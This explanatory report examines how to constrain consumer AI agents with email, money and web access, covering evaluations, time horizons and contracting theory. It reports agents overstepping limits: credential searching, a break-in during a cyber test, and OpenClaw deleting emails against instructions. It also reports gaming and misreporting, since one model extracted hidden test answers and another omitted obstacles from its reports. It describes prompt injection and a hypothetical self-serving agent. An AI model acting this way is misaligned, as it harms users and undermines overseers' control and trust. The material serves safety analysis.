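# Constraining general-purpose AI agents that have email, money and internet access

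## What these agents are and why their limits are hard to set

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. Where a chatbot can draft a letter to an energy supplier, an agent can also send it, read the reply and pay the bill. Most agents still do software work, but in the second half of 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Google each offered the general public an agent with access to email, payment cards and the open web.

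Whoever gives an agent access to email, money and the internet must decide what it may do and make sure it does no more. That decision is manageable for an ordinary program because a programmer wrote out the steps beforehand, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, from a request in plain English.

### The loop

A household might set up an agent and tell it to "get my monthly bills down". The agent can read and send email from one mailbox, pay from a current account holding $4,000, and browse the web.

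An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, runs the agent in a cycle. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, describes the steps. The harness sends the model its context, which is the user's request and every tool call so far with its result. The model returns either the name of a tool and the values to put into it, or a signal that the task is complete. If the model has named a tool, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model.

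In the first round, the household's agent has only the request, and the model might call a mailbox search for "invoice". The harness runs the search and returns, say, forty emails. The model might open the broadband bill in the second round and the provider's price page in the third. In the twentieth, it might write to the provider to ask for a discount.

The model has no direct access to the mailbox or the bank account. It writes text that names an action, and the harness carries it out. This helps with control because other software can refuse the action before it happens. But control is made harder because whatever a tool returns goes into the same history as the user's request, so an email from a stranger becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step.

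### Narrow tools and general tools

An agent's action space is the set of all actions its tools allow it to take. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, gives the example of ChatGPT, which cannot reach a user's Google Drive files unaided. The user can give it access by switching on a tool made for Drive, by supplying a browser and a Google login, or by supplying a tool for running code and an access key. Withholding the Drive tool therefore does not prevent access if the agent still has the browser and the login.

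That case depends on the difference between narrow and general tools. Suppose the household's agent had a tool that could pay only the electricity company. With $4,000 in the account, it could make 400,000 different payments, one for each cent. But those payments are easy to describe, so a single line of code that refuses anything above $150 can deal with all of them.

A browser tool's few functions (open a page, click, type, scroll) give almost no idea of what an agent can do with them. A click can cancel an insurance policy on one page and close a cookie notice on another. The agent's call gives the coordinates of the click, so software that checks the call has to work out from the page what the click would do. Stein contrasts a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, whose uses and risks are plain, with a browser tool, which can download a file the task needs or a piece of malware.

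### What developers have been giving agents

Stein's study is also the largest count so far of the tools that agents have. It covers tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 that lets developers offer a tool to any agent. Developers publish their tools in small programs called MCP servers, each containing one or more tools. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry named Smithery and found 73,338 candidate servers. After removing duplicates, entries that no GitHub user had endorsed and entries that were not working servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with a total of 177,436 tools.

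A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Six experts agreed with the model 72% of the time on whether a server was narrow or general, so the figures on generality are less reliable. To estimate use, Stein took monthly downloads from the two main public libraries of code packages, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

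Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. General tools, mostly for operating a browser or a whole computer, drove much of the increase. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of downloads of general servers involved some power to act. Nearly all read-only tools were narrow. Developers have been adding the power to act mainly to general tools, whose effects are hardest to predict.

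Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads. Finance's share is small by comparison. Stein compared the number of action tools for each occupation with a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputations. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of that scale, but high-stakes financial occupations have more of them than the general pattern would predict. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payers have fewer ways to get money back.

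The rise to 65% is good evidence of what developers want agents to do, but weak evidence of what agents do on an average day, and weaker still for agents in the home. A download shows only that someone installed a server, and an installed payment tool may sit unused or make a thousand payments. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with nine reading tools and one that deletes files adds nine parts reading to one part action, whatever agents do with it. The downloads leave out the ready-made connections in chatbot apps, which a household would normally use to link its mailbox. Stein concedes that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

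### The agents on sale in late 2026

For home use, the companies' own announcements are a better guide. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates for its user, with "lowering a bill" as one example. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card number. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* lists Google Workspace (which includes Gmail), Ticketmaster, Spotify and Apple Health among the services it connects to. Muse had over 10 million users by November, according to Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*.

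OpenAI's agents are called dots. They launched in late September, each with its own cloud computer, and OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). A dot connects to Google, Microsoft or iCloud mail and calendars, to Google Drive and to more than 10,000 plugins. With the user's permission it can log in to websites with saved passwords, and in the United States it can pay from a ChatGPT wallet, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026). The first everyday use listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, which is nearly the same as the household's request.

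In November, Google made the task mode of its Gemini assistant, which had cost $19.99, free in six countries (Rijo, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026). Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* lists email, calendar, passwords, payment cards and more than 60 outside apps. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes do similar work for people willing to set them up themselves.

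### Four reasons for a harmful action

In March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described how it screens its coding agent's actions. Its account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

At the top of the list is overeagerness, which means taking an action that is meant to serve the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. One of Anthropic's agents hit a login error and, instead of asking, began searching the system for other credentials (passwords, tokens or keys that let their holder act in an account). The household's agent might cancel the home insurance to lower the monthly bills. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving.

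An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing job. The agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have been someone else's. The household's agent might cancel a daughter's phone contract because it believed the line was old and unused.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text in an email, web page or file written by someone other than its user and treats it as an instruction. For example, a marketing email might contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address.

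The remaining reason is that the model pursues a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. A hypothetical example is an agent that cancels every subscription in a household except the one that pays for the agent. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it tests each model for it. Misalignment is harder to separate from overeagerness than the list suggests. Tiffany and colleagues used the word "misaligned", in quotation marks, for an agent that took improper actions in pursuit of a harmless goal, but that agent might count as overeager by Anthropic's definitions.

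The right remedy depends on the cause. Filtering incoming email won't stop an overzealous agent from cancelling the insurance, and a clearer request from the user does little against a planted instruction. Blocking the action works in all four cases, as Anthropic points out, as long as something other than the misbehaving model does it.

### Instructed limits and enforced limits

An instructed limit is a rule that developers or users tell or train the model to follow, and it holds only if the model complies. An enforced limit is a rule that software outside the model applies, whatever the model does. The household sets an instructed limit when it writes "never pay more than $200 without asking me". That limit is also enforced if the payment tool rejects every payment above $200 that the household hasn't approved.

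Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested agents with specialised jobs on three sets of tasks. When rules that software could have enforced were written only in the model's instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. An airline agent, for example, could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because only its instructions prohibited this. Better models help, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 on the airline test set cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Both models are older than those behind the agents now on sale, which may well do better again. Even if violations are rarer, a household with one bank account may care more about a single bad payment than about the average.

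The simplest way to enforce a limit is to withhold a tool. Google lets users link bank accounts to Gemini to analyse their spending but not to make purchases, as Bonk reported in *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026). Muse users can likewise let the agent read email but not send it, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. But a more general tool can give the agent the same ability. If the household removed the payment tool but left the agent a browser and the saved bank password, the agent could still try to pay through the bank's website.

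Buyers cannot always tell from a product description whether software enforces a limit or the model has been trained to follow it. Google promises a "hard spending cap", which suggests software that refuses the payment, but adds that Gemini "is designed to stay within your budget", which would fit a model trained not to overspend.

### Why nobody can write the full list

An enforced limit needs a rule precise enough for software to check, and such rules are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a tool they call send_money. Calling it is right when the user has asked for a refund to the person who sent money last week, but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. The only purpose anyone can fix in advance for such an agent is to do what the user asks, so a permanent rule must either allow send_money, which leaves the user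 open to theft during the inbox summary, or forbid it, which prevents the refund. Writing a new rule for each request works better, but the agent still learns whom to repay, and how much, only after it has read the transactions.

Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reviewing 80 published tests of agent security and safety. They found that 85% stated no rule precise enough to verify. The rest all concerned agents with a bounded job and a fixed set of tools, for which someone can write out the rules. One example is an airline agent that can look up and refund tickets and has no internet access.

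The household could have bought something like that, such as a program that compares energy tariffs. It would be much safer but much less useful. Google's announcement describes a surprise electricity bill of $389. Gemini used old statements in the mail and the utility's website to trace it to a heat pump that came on at about four in the afternoon, when power cost most. This is a company's anecdote about its own product, but it illustrates the attraction of a more general agent. Someone listing permitted ways to lower a bill would probably have thought of switching supplier but might easily have missed the heating schedule. The breadth that lets an agent find good ideas nobody listed also lets it find bad ones.

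For payments, the household can cap the damage instead of relying on a list, because without an overdraft the agent cannot pay out more than the $4,000 in the account. Email has no comparable limit. A single message can accept a two-year contract or give notice on the insurance, and neither shows up as a payment on the day.

The household's own wording also makes limits harder to set. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a loose rule, which may let harmful actions through, and "get my monthly bills down" is very vague. The actions available to an agent can also change after someone has listed them. Muse can build its own connections to outside services, and Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president for AI products, told Engadget that it "isn't really limited in what it can do". The models change too, and a more capable one can do more with the same browser and mailbox.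 OpenAI had expanded the range of models behind its dots by December, little more than two months after the first users started using them.

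## Finding out what the model is able to do

People who set limits for an agent need to know what it could do without them. A rule written for a model that can only fill in forms may be useless against one that can also get past a login page. Developers find this out through capability evaluation, which tests what a model is able to do rather than what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to empty a household's bank account but never try to.

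### How developers test for ability

Some of the best-documented tests come from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The evaluators connect the model to a harness and try it on a small set of practice tasks. They pick the harness that suits it best and fix whatever makes it fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. This work is called elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability in a test through better prompts, tools or training. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, look for cheating, and check that the model did not just use up its allowance of text. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

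Elicitation matters because an agent's failure at a task is much weaker evidence about its ability than a success. An agent that fails to break into a test server may lack the skill, or it may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it look less able than it is. That is presumably why OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, along with the finished one. METR also got the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness.

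Developers compare the results with danger thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds named High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol High for cybersecurity and biology and below High for self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, quoting OpenAI's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that by November Sol's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at Critical for cybersecurity and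 High for self-improvement.

These thresholds are about catastrophes, and none marks the point at which a model can talk a broadband company into a cheaper contract or take over an insurance account. Outside testers also concentrate on catastrophes and have little time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release in September and tested it on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, so one task was a contest to train a small language model quickly. A company that sells a bill-cutting agent therefore has to write its own tests for what that agent could do to a household.

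### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose the household's agent has 30 tools. Each call in a sequence of five can use any of them, so there are 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible sequences. An evaluator who checked one a minute, day and night, would need 46 years. Adding one more tool would create another 4.3 million sequences. The count also excludes differences in what goes into each call, such as the amount of a payment or the wording of an email.

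Most of those sequences are pointless, so a sensible evaluator starts from a harmful outcome and works back to the calls that could produce it. This method only covers outcomes and routes that somebody has thought of. For example, the household's agent could use its browser to request a password reset on the insurer's website, search the mailbox for the reset email, open it, follow the link and choose a new password. After about five calls, the agent would control an account whose password nobody gave it. Testing the browser and the mailbox separately would not reveal this.

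The same model can also do more once someone improves its harness, the software around it. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the progress between April and December 2025 came from two new harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing with them. METR now lists both among the harnesses it chooses from. The claim about progress is plausible but hard to check, because a major Claude Code update came out with a new model, Opus 4.5, and working engineers noticed both at once.

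OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so even OpenAI's own finding depends on what the model is given. Astra is also the model behind OpenAI's dots. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on dots to Astra's safety report on 29 September, weeks after releasing the model. The model was the same, but as a dot it could use those 10,000 or more plugins. Even if each plugin held only one tool, there would be at least 10²⁰ possible sequences of five calls, and no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

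### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Since nobody can list everything a model can do, METR summarises its ability in one number. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's results. In its basic form, the curve is

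p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, the task length at which p(t) equals one half.

A 50% horizon overstates what a model can do when it has to be reliable. A household would want at least 99% reliability from an agent that pays its bills. With k = 1, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, the formula gives an 80% horizon of H/4 and a 99% horizon of H/99. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

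The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

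METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer scores them all, that none involves dealing with another agent, and that few penalize mistakes. METR had itself pointed out these differences from real work. Cutting a household's bills differs from the test tasks in all three ways. No program can score whether cheaper insurance was a good idea, the broadband company negotiates, and the household may be unable to reinstate a cancelled policy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including operating a computer through its screen, but very different horizons. A twelve-hour horizon in software is therefore poor evidence of how well a model handles an insurer's website.

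Much of the damage an agent could do at home takes little time. A person can cancel an insurance policy in five minutes, for example. The ability to complete longer tasks matters here mostly because the agent can keep going after obstacles that would have stopped an older model, such as a refused login or a form that requires a missing document.

### When the hard tasks run out

To place a model on its scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By early 2026, it had too few tasks that models failed. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) described its newly enlarged suite as already "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.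 In May, it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, which contained the entire Mythos Preview interval, so nobody could say with confidence from these figures alone which model was more able.

The analysts' choices also affect the results. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the enlarged suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%.

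Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

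GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different kind of trouble, because it cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol did so more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

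| How METR counted the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based that on test scores supplied by OpenAI and on extrapolating the long-term trend in AI. METR's usual rule counts a model as failing a task if it digs the answer out of the test's hidden files. The resulting score leaves out the skill the model has shown at getting round a barrier, which matters to anyone setting limits.

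METR has since built a harder suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

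Adding longer tasks extends the scale but doesn't make it precise. Timing several experts on a month-long task means paying each of them for a month, so evaluators tend to estimate the time instead. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had already noted that the human times for METR's longest tasks were more often guesses than measurements. Models were also doing work well beyond the old suite before the new one appeared. In April, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program.

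### How quickly an assessment ages

If the horizon of the best models doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a horizon of two hours measured in January becomes sixteen hours by the next January. The result depends heavily on d. The seven-month doubling time that METR found for the years since 2019 gives a factor of 3.3 over a year, and the 89-day doubling time it found for the years since 2024 gives a factor of 17.

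A particular model does not improve by itself, so a good test of it stays valid as long as its tools and harness stay the same. But companies change the models behind their agents, so an earlier assessment of an agent may describe a model that the agent no longer uses.

Experienced forecasters have found their predictions too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. The record at the time was about five hours. By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours, and she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, though she did not take the twelve-hour figure literally.

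Official assessments have the same problem. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. That October, its leaders published an extra update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up, and cited a rise in the software horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which implies a doubling time of a little over four months.

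The pace of improvement may be rising. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because it used AI in the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a best estimate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At twice the speed, an assessment that used to stay current for a year would stay current for six months.

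That figure is uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

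### When a developer "cannot rule out" an ability

Sometimes a model does too well on tests for its developer to call it safe, but the tests are too incomplete to show that it is dangerous. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network and tool access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold.

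For those 25 days OpenAI acted as if the dangerous ability were real. That was sensible, since waiting for proof would have meant running a Critical model under the rules for a weaker one. If the suspicion had been wrong, the precaution would have delayed some work. The stakes are much smaller in a household, but it is still safer to assume that the agent can reset the insurer's password if nobody has shown that it can't.

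A threshold can also be worded too loosely for more testing to settle whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has one for models that dramatically speed up its own research, and in November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought this indefensible days after METR had estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times. thezvi also complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying what result would have counted as crossing. Cotra, judging from METR's report and Anthropic's policy, thought the threshold had probably been crossed already. The disagreement is partly about what "dramatic" means.

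### How far growth can be forecast

Perhaps none of this matters much if capability grows steadily, because a developer can then plan for next year's model without having seen it. There is real evidence that it does. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots off to infinity. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, also shows a fairly regular trend. Even thezvi, who believes that progress is speeding up, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. The acceleration is clear once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. A household can only buy public models, so the steadier line may be the better guide for it,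 at least until those internal models go on sale.

A steady average can hide sudden jumps in particular abilities, though, such as solving a problem without writing out the intermediate steps. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, forecast that the horizon for this kind of reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then ran Astra on the same tasks and put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. On that estimate, an ability forecast for about 2030 arrived in 2026, years before anyone relying on the forecast would have started to worry about it. The estimate is rough because these tasks, too, were almost too easy to measure Astra's limit.

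The household needs to know whether its agent can now do some particular thing that it could not do in the spring, such as getting through an insurer's identity check. The main weakness of planning by index is that the household can't learn this from a 10% rise in overall capability.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts are too high. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research, and finds that models complete far shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He may well be right about messy work, since METR's November results also show models lagging on judgement. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will soon run its own research,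 but the household still has reason to worry, because an agent that uses websites well but has poor judgement might cancel the insurance.

More capable models may also be better at staying within limits, which would partly offset the added risks of their greater ability. OpenAI built a test after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Anthropic likewise describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than the company's recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep its boundaries.

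A fall from 48% to zero is large enough to take seriously, even though both companies graded their own products and some models can tell when they are being tested. But the improvement has not continued with every release. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, the new model does about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind and is more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. A household agent that did this might report that it had switched the energy supplier without mentioning the exit fee.

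## Telling the agent what it may and may not do

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limits into the request. The household could add "but don't cancel anything important" to "get my monthly bills down". This probably helps, but the instruction won't cover every case, the agent can lose track of it halfway through a long job, and a model can refuse in its reply to do something that it has just done with a tool.

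### Why every agreement has gaps

Economists and lawyers studied this problem long before AI, in cases where one person hires another to act for them. Their ideal is a complete contract, which specifies what the hired person should do, and what they earn for it, in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons nobody can write such a contract and applies them to AI. People cannot foresee every situation, working out and writing down the ones they do foresee may cost more than it is worth, and some conditions are too vague or too well hidden for a court to check.

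Contracts that look complete usually leave things out. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Taken literally, it requires the grower to deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas are rotten, but neither side means that.

People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can decide then. The same is true of the household, which cannot know what the broadband company will offer until the agent asks.

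Incomplete contracts work because people also meet obligations that the contract doesn't state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A person paid by the box walks around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that other people would blame her for breaking it, and that her employer might charge her or dismiss her, her reputation might suffer, or she might feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

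### The gaps in "get my monthly bills down"

The household's request leaves nearly everything to implied terms. The agent could lower the monthly total by cancelling the home insurance, by telling the broadband company about a rival offer that doesn't exist, or by claiming a low-income discount the household doesn't qualify for. It could dispute a valid card charge so that the bank takes the money back from the shop. It could also stop paying the water company, which would lower this month's spending but add a late fee to next month's.

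The household can forbid each of these as it thinks of them, but each prohibition leaves something similar open:

| The household adds | The agent could still |
|---|---|
| "Don't cancel any insurance" | raise the deductible from $500 to $5,000 |
| "Don't change the deductible" | move to an insurer that doesn't cover floods |
| "Don't lie to suppliers" | fail to mention the lodger to the new insurer |
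| "Don't dispute valid charges" | dispute a charge because it can't find the receipt |
| "Don't leave bills unpaid" | pay the minimum on the credit card and let the interest build up |

Broader rules have other drawbacks. "Don't cancel anything" stops the agent from cancelling the insurance, but also from cancelling a streaming service nobody watches. "Do nothing we would object to" covers every case, but the agent still has to judge what we would object to, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

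The trouble comes partly from the household asking for something easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw here on the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. A strong reward for the measurable part pulls effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test practice, and mechanics whose pay depends on completed repairs make repairs that the car didn't need. The household can easily read its monthly total off a statement, but it won't notice weaker insurance until it needs to make a claim. The economists advise rewarding the measurable part less strongly, so the household might do better to ask for savings that don't make anything else worse than to ask for the lowest possible bills.

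### What could fill the gaps for a model

A model has no wages or career to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties of this kind are hard to apply to a machine. They suggest imitating internal penalties such as guilt and shame instead. People feel these when they imagine how others would judge them, and a machine could similarly assign a penalty to any action that it predicts a community would condemn. They warn against building in a fixed list of values, because the right action depends on the circumstances. A robot carrying boxes should normally avoid breaking a vase in its path, but the vase no longer matters if the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients.

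Their proposal requires a machine to predict what people would object to and to give those objections enough weight when it acts. In 2018 the prediction looked very hard. Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and most could explain why a family wouldn't want its home insurance cancelled. It is less certain that they act on that knowledge.

Developers try to train models to follow their instructions. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This makes bad behaviour less likely but not impossible, so a rule learned in training is still an instructed limit.

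Training has gaps as well, because a reward is an incomplete contract. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system scored well by circling among the targets that gave points and never finished the race. People who rate a bill-cutting agent could make a similar mistake if they see a lower bill and a polite summary but not the new policy's exclusions.

### When the agent loses the instruction

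In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent started deleting. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, and then ran to its computer and shut it down. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

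Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history nearly fills that window, the harness has a model summarize the history and replaces it with the summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger this, unlike her test inbox. By her account, the agent still had its task after compaction but had lost the condition she had attached to it. She wasn't certain this was the full explanation, because she thought she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she earlier removed such instructions from the agent's files.

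Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested her explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They built an email agent on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and gave it an inbox of 460 messages. They asked it to suggest deletions and, like Yue, told it not to act until they said so. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words). The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted sessions in five ways, with messages such as "Keep going" that did not approve any deletions.

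The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 resulting sessions, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the researchers repeated the instruction in their first message after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13.

These figures support Yue's account fairly well. The summary left out the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, or 37%. When the summary included the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions, or 8%. The percentages are rough because the 100 sessions used only 20 different summaries.

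Wang and colleagues also planted 15 other standing instructions, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average the summaries kept 17% of them, which is less surprising given that a history of 100,000 tokens shrank about 182-fold. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model they tried as a summariser, kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of session.

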